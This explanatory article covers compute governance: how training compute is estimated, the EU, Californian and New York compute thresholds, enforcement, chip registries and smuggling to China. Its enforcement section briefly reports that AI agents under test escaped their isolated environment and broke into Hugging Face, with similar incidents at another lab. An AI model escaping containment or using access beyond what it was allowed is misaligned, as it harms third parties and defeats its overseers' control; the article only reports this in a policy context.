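# Data-centre audits and compute governance as controls on frontier AI training

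## Training compute and why regulators measure it

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres, or knowledge about them, to govern the development of artificial intelligence ("compute" means computing power). It rests on the fact that training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, requires running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A government that knows where those chips are and what they are doing can ask for reports about the training, attach duties to it or try to limit it.

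A data-centre audit, one instrument of compute governance, is an outside check of which AI chips a facility holds and what its operator uses them for. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a different kind of audit on 3 August 2026. State agencies collect information on power, water, financing, ownership and effects on neighbours from data centres that want to join the grid, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). This information does not show which chips a building holds or what they compute. The order also does not cover centres with their own power plants, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

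### Inside a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input text to predict what comes next. Training sets the parameters. The chips take a batch of text, already split into short pieces called tokens, and compute the model's prediction for each next token. They compare the predictions with the real text, calculate the small change to each parameter that would have reduced the error, make those changes, and repeat the process with the next batch. A training run is one continuous period of this process on a given set of chips.

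Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because its figures are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. It also gives the number of chips and the speed at which they ran. The team planned 1.2 million steps for the main part of the run, and in most of them the chips processed 16 million tokens at once. The model is no longer at the frontier, but developers of newer models do not publish most of these figures.

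Nearly all the work of training consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model. The processor in an ordinary computer does relatively few at a time, while an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, does thousands at once. Llama's parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model does not fit on even a server of eight. Meta spread it over as many as 16,384 H100s, which had to exchange results at every step, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. Over a 54-day period, the team counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned.

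In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. It acquires language and a great deal of knowledge this way, but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. For Llama, it took six rounds, in which people compared pairs of answers and the team trained the model on the better ones. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, which does not change its parameters.

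Post-training now accounts for a larger share of training compute than it used to. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres, describes the change in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. By its account, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when researchers found ways to put far more into post-training. A count that stops at the end of pretraining therefore misses more compute than it once did.

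Inference uses the same chips as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. So a building full of AI chips may be used to train a frontier model, test hundreds of small ideas or answer customers' questions, and its use may change within a day.

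### Two ways to count the operations

The first method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes approximately six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the model's prediction, and about four to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

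In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the usual practice is to count only those active parameters in the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this practice. Its table includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and which its developer trained on 17 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all of them by mistake would give about 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times too high and slightly above the figure for Llama. The formula also leaves out the computation that grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once, so it underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents.

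The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The chips spend the rest of their time waiting, mostly for data from memory or from other chips. Meta measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each H100 in its main configuration and put utilisation at 41%, which implies a peak of roughly 980 trillion. At 40% of that peak, 16,384 chips do about 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is an estimate from Meta's figures, and the calendar time was probably longer, since useful training filled only a little over 90% of the elapsed time and part of the run used 8,192 chips.

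Having both formulas helps a regulator because different people hold the inputs. The developer knows the parameters and tokens, while the operator of the data centre, often another company, knows how many chips ran and for how long. If a developer declares a small model but the operator's records show 16,000 chips busy for three months, the regulator has reason to ask about the difference. The mismatch alone does not prove wrongdoing, since failed runs or experiments could explain it.

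The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times the figure for Llama. No developer appears to have published a figure for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders have to guess. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, based on the memory and speed of the available hardware. The method is reasonable, but Anthropic has confirmed none of this, and such an estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

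### Why the count interests regulators

Regulators measure the number of arithmetic steps used in training because it is related to what models can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, calls training compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact. The paper bases this on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters.

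Meta's team used the regularity to plan Llama. It trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated them to a budget 3,800 times larger than the biggest test. The curves pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters, which is why Llama has 405 billion. The team also forecast the large model's score on a test of science questions, partly from data on older models, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The success is narrow because all the new models shared one training recipe, and Sastry and colleagues note that particular abilities can still appear suddenly.

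Training compute also appeals to regulators because developers must set the compute budget before a run starts, when there is no model to test yet. Several laws therefore tie duties to the amount of training compute, even though post-training and better algorithms have weakened the link between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

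### Four properties of compute

Data, algorithms and skilled people also matter to AI, and a government could try to regulate any of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest to govern because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and its supply chain is concentrated. Each of these four claims is partly true.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster has a large physical footprint. By the paper's calculation, 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. The building can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and it needs permits and a power supply. Epoch AI finds such sites using satellite images and permit records. The largest it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. But as these sites grow, individual training runs become harder to detect. Meta's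 16,384 chips would be about 1% of Colossus 2, and the whole site could repeat the Llama run in less than 18 hours if it matched Meta's efficiency. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are in it.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost; in the 1970s the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could cut off their access. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

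Export controls are the hardest test of this property so far. The United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (an H100-equivalent expresses the power of any mix of chips as a number of H100s). Her median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China, or forty clusters of the size Meta used for Llama. Chips are easier to withhold than algorithms, but if smuggling is on that scale, a ban makes access slower and more expensive without cutting it off.

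People with access to the records can quantify training compute by counting the chips and reading their speed and memory off the data sheet. Outsiders have a much harder time. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which reverses the reasoning of regulators, who want to use compute as a clue to capability. Estimates of whole fleets are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It is also unclear what should be counted, because newer chips can do more operations per second by using shorter, less precise numbers, so two runs with the same number of operations need not have done the same amount of useful work. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the methods of measurement are not fully standardised. A legal duty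 to report would fix the lack of disclosure, but developers would still need a standard way to measure what they report.

A few companies design advanced AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the large majority of them. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms can track or block chip shipments without monitoring thousands of buyers. However, chip design is becoming less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, double that of the previous quarter. Nvidia's records would not include any of these chips. Chinese firms are also developing their own supply chain, and critics of the export controls worry that the controls have sped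 up this work. Ownership, meanwhile, is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### The parts of a control system

A rule about training compute needs a good deal of machinery behind it. A complete system has six steps:

1. Set a rule. Lawmakers or the parties to a treaty choose what triggers a duty, usually an amount of training compute or the size of a cluster, and what the developer then has to do.
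2. Know where the chips are. The authority follows sales, resales and rentals closely enough to say who controls how much computing power.
3. Find hidden sites. Analysts look for data centres whose owners have not declared them to the authority.
4. Inspect declared sites. Inspectors go into the buildings that owners have reported and compare the chips there with the declaration.
5. Verify workloads. A workload is the job that a set of chips is running, and technical checks establish whether the chips ran the declared one and nothing else.
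6. Respond to a breach. Somebody with the power to do so imposes a fine, cuts off the supply of chips or, between states, applies pressure of another kind.

A gap in one check can undermine the others. An inspector can count every chip in a declared building and still not know about a second building that the owner didn't declare. Even a complete inventory of both wouldn't show whether the chips were used to serve customers or to train a new model. Some proposals would build part of the control system into the chips, so that a chip reports its location or works only with permission.

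How much monitoring a government needs depends on its aim. The most modest aim is to know who is training large models, where, and on what scale. Reports from developers and cloud companies provide much of this information, and missing a training run leaves a gap in the government's knowledge but does not defeat the policy. A more demanding aim is to put conditions on training, such as requiring the developer to test the model or protect it against theft. The authority then has to learn of a run early enough to apply the conditions and know which company is responsible for it.

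A cap or a pause forbids training above some amount of compute, either permanently or for a time. Developers have an incentive to break such a rule, because one that trains in secret gains on every competitor that complies. Rivals have little reason to stop unless they expect cheating to be caught, so the rule depends on the search for hidden sites and on workload verification far more than a reporting duty does.

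Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms for all three aims, including mandatory reports by cloud providers, physical limits on how many chips an owner can link together, and schemes in which several parties must approve a large training run. They found that some mechanisms were already being piloted while others still needed basic research, and they disagreed among themselves about which ones, if any, would be desirable.

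## Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of chips in one cluster, above which legal duties apply. The European Union, California and New York have each written one into law, at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A developer that exceeds one of these thresholds must send a notice, assess risks or publish documents, but may still train the model. Caps on training compute have so far appeared only in proposals, mostly for international treaties. Authorities rely mainly on developers to report that they have exceeded a threshold, because developers count the operations themselves.

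### The laws and their numbers

The United States set a threshold first, in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including its safety test results and the measures protecting it against theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone with a cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak performance, and such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26-operation threshold.

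The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's definition contains no simple test for this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. This threshold is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

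The Act itself sets the threshold for the heavier duties at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. Companies based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer the model there. Openly released models above the threshold lose the exemptions from documentation duties that smaller ones have.

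California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and update it annually, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers.

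New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments introduced California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

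| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Maximum penalty | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | None | Report training, safety tests and security measures to the federal government | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
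| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report risk assessments and incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | Publish safety protocols, report safety incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

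The penalties differ more than the thresholds do. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, while the same company would risk at most $1 million for a violation in California. Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but few sales could train a model above 10^26 operations and avoid the main duties in both states. None of these laws provides for inspectors to count chips in data centres. Duties to hire outside auditors, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, are a separate matter.

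### What goes into the count

Under the EU rules, a provider can estimate its training compute from the chips used or from the model's parameters and training tokens. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so switching to lower-precision numbers does not reduce the total.

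The 30% margin makes it uncertain whether a model near the threshold exceeds it, but makes no difference for models far above it. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is below the threshold, but the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25 and the estimate would still be within the margin.

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining and post-training. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

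The Commission lets providers leave out several things:

- testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave, which measures the model without improving it;
- experiments whose only product is knowledge, such as research that leads to a more efficient training method;
- failed attempts at making synthetic data, if the developer discards the results;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
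- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations whose only purpose is to save memory.

The list does not mention abandoned pretraining runs. On a plain reading of the general rule, such a run does not count if none of its parameters end up in the final model. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy counts. The exclusion of experiments is probably the largest in practice. If other developers experiment as much as OpenAI did in 2024, the legal count may cover only a minority of the compute they use for research and training.

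Distillation leaves a more awkward gap. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, uses 2 × 10^24 to generate answers with it, and uses another 5 × 10^24 to train a small model on those answers. The small model's total is 7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold of 10^25, even though much of its ability comes from a parent trained with ten times that amount. The Commission can still decide to apply the stricter rules to the small model, but only if it knows the model exists.

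Compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not towards the 10^23 threshold for smaller models, which includes only compute that directly updates the parameters.

The American definitions are shorter. RAISE counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Like SB 53, it includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Neither statute has a list of inclusions and exclusions like the Commission's, so two developers could in good faith treat synthetic data differently under the same law.

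### Changing an existing model

Developers usually keep developing a model after they release it. Under EU rules, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the provider later does to the model counts as part of the same model and adds to its compute total. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that receives another 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold after pretraining, possibly after release, so the provider has to keep tracking the total.

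An outside company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

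The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet this test and that the rule was primarily forward-looking. A developer that makes such a modification to an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for the modification, so it documents what it changed and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the developer has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

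### One model's path through the EU procedure

An American developer, for example, might plan to train a language model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and sell access to it in Europe. Training on those tokens would take 6 × 300 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer also expects to use 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training. The total is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU threshold and a little less than the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

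The developer must make this estimate before the pretraining run starts, since it has to plan its use of chips by then. Once it knows that the model will pass 10^25, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If its estimate had been 9 × 10^24, it could have started without notifying, but would have had to track its actual use and notify within two weeks of learning that the total would pass 10^25.

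The notification gives the developer's estimate of training compute to two significant figures, "3.0 × 10^25 FLOP", and describes how the developer arrived at it. The developer does not need permission or a reply before training. Because the developer supplies every number, officials would need the data-centre operator's records to check the estimate independently.

The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It must show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, before training is complete, forecasts from smaller models. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not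 as proof that there is none.

The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can reopen the question if the information turns out to be incomplete or misleading. If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first send the developer a draft of its decision and hear the developer's response.

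Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the same amount of training compute can lead to a different result over time. In early 2023, a model trained with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about seventeen times as much, so the developer in this example would now have a better case for an exception, provided that the model's test results are also well behind. If the test results were good, the argument would fail whatever the model's size.

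If a developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk, with duties that apply from the moment the model met the condition. It can also fine the developer. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold too, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In that case the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

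Suppose a French company adapts the finished model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. If the company knows how much compute the original training used, the threshold is one third of that figure, or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The adaptation is well below this, so the original developer remains the only provider. If the company does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and the company has to notify the Commission. Its duties can therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed.

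In the United States, the model would trigger none of the duties in SB 53 or RAISE, because it would need more than three times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations. The 10^26 reporting rule in Biden's order would not have applied to it either. The developer might still have duties in California, but only because of another, larger model.

### How many models the thresholds catch

The best public count is for the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, according to the technology news site The Stack. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP had passed 30 by June 2025. Both counts rely on Epoch AI's estimates from public information, so they exclude any models that companies have kept secret. They also include models that nobody offers in the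 EU.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months. For 10^26, there are estimates for individual models but no good count of how many exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 exceeds it by a factor of five, and other large models of 2026 very likely exceed it too.

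A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training compute grows. If the compute used for frontier language models keeps growing fivefold a year, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations in about 17 months. When European legislators negotiated the 10^25 threshold in 2023, a handful of models exceeded it. It now also covers models well behind the frontier, and the providers of those models can request exceptions case by case.

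The European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new act of parliament. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. A higher threshold would free smaller developers from duties they arguably don't need. It would also remove distilled and highly efficient models from the automatic rule, so the Commission would have to identify them itself.

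California and New York set the compute threshold in statute, so changing it requires a vote of the legislature. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year. Pozza and colleagues report that New York has given a new state office the power to make rules under the RAISE Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, belongs to this group if its weights count as placed on the EU market.

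By November 2026, known enforcement was limited to requests for information. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. The Commission's AI Office then asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) called them an investigation, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

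The AI Office sent a second set of questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said that information requests were the usual first step and that a formal investigation could follow.

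The case has exposed a disagreement about when the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market but not those still in testing, since the Act largely exempts research and development before release. A Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. No court has ruled on the question.

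Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market matters for control over training, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The European Commission counts some internal use, if that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps its developer do research may well not count.

None of the reported questions concerned a FLOP count, so the accuracy of developers' own estimates remains untested. The Commission would probably need a whistleblower or the data centre's records to discover an understated count, because there would be no victim to complain, whereas an incident that damages another company tends to become public.

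### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could replace the American state laws with a federal one, a step known as preemption. The Senate rejected an early attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

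An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and critics such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center dispute that federal agencies can do so on their own. The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

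Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

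A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two of these areas are central to SB 53 and RAISE. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

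The revision followed the midterm elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may advance the new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a debate in Washington on 1 December, the industry's representative asked for a single national standard and a Utah legislator defended the states' right to act. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, so SB 53 remained in force and RAISE was due to take effect a month later.

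## Tracking chips and rented computing power

Legal thresholds depend on what developers report about themselves. To check these reports, a regulator needs to know which companies control large numbers of AI chips, including rented ones. No government appears to keep a complete register. The closest equivalent is the American export control system, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has tried since October 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, so it has had to find out where chips go after the first sale. Its record is the main practical evidence on how well tracking works.

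### From the design office to the data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For advanced AI chips this is usually TSMC. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit, called dies, on a round slice of silicon. A packaging firm, or TSMC itself, separates the dies and joins the working ones to their memory. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro puts the finished chips into machines, often eight to a machine, and sells the machines to a cloud company, a data-centre operator or a reseller.

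| Step | Who knows where the chips are | What a registry would record |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nobody yet, since only a design exists | Chip model, speed, memory |
| Fabrication | Foundry | Number of working dies, and for which designer |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging firm and designer | A serial number for each finished chip |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server |
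| First sale | Seller, buyer and shipper | Owner, delivery address, date |
| Resale | The two parties, and often nobody else | New owner and address |
| Operation | Data-centre operator | Building, and any chips broken or scrapped |

Chips are easiest to track at the stages where a few firms handle all of them, and American rules already make use of this. Since January 2025, under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries and packaging firms have had to do more to find out whom they are working for. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centres, which needs a licence, unless they can show otherwise or the designer has a trusted status. The concern is that a buyer who cannot get Nvidia's chips may order its own from TSMC under another company's name. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the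 ways to overcome the presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the change immediately disrupts business for chip designers in countries such as Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

The exporter is responsible for obtaining a licence and the recipient for preventing diversion, but nobody in the supply chain has to keep a chip's whole history. Nvidia may know only the server maker that bought a chip, and the server maker may know only the reseller. The owner of the data centre may know even less, because many data centres only rent out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. These operators can be liable if restricted chips or customers are in their buildings, though they may have assumed that export controls did not concern them (Mondaq, 2026). Mondaq advises them to find out which chips they house, who owns and uses them,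 and for what.

### What a registry would add

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Sellers would report each chip and its buyer, later owners would report transfers, and officials would check samples of the chips in person.

A registry's main advantage is that it lets an authority detect missing chips by comparing production with ownership records. Suppose packaging firms report a million finished chips in a year, and registered owners account for 950,000 of them. The authority then knows that 50,000 chips are missing, enough for three clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It may not know who took them, but it can start by finding and questioning the last registered owner of each one. Without a registry, investigators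 have to begin with a tip or a suspicious shipment.

The sums show a gap only if owners report honestly or somebody checks. An owner who has sold 2,000 chips to a smuggler can go on listing them at the old address and later report them as broken. A registry that began today would also have to cover several years of chips that companies have bought and sometimes resold.

Governments are introducing parts of a registry anyway. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the same month, the United States introduced monthly reports on certain shipments to American companies in five countries. Neither measure tracks a chip from one owner to the next. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require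 exported chips to report their location.

### How many chips reached China

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Juniewicz, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and use different units. Both infer the total from scattered evidence, since the people who know the true number are hiding it.

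Court cases provide the strongest evidence, but they cover a small part of the estimated flow of smuggled chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. According to the US Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that people working with another defendant replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan", in American warehouses.

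At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. That is less than 2% of even Juniewicz's low estimate. Either many similar operations have escaped prosecution or the estimates are too high, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

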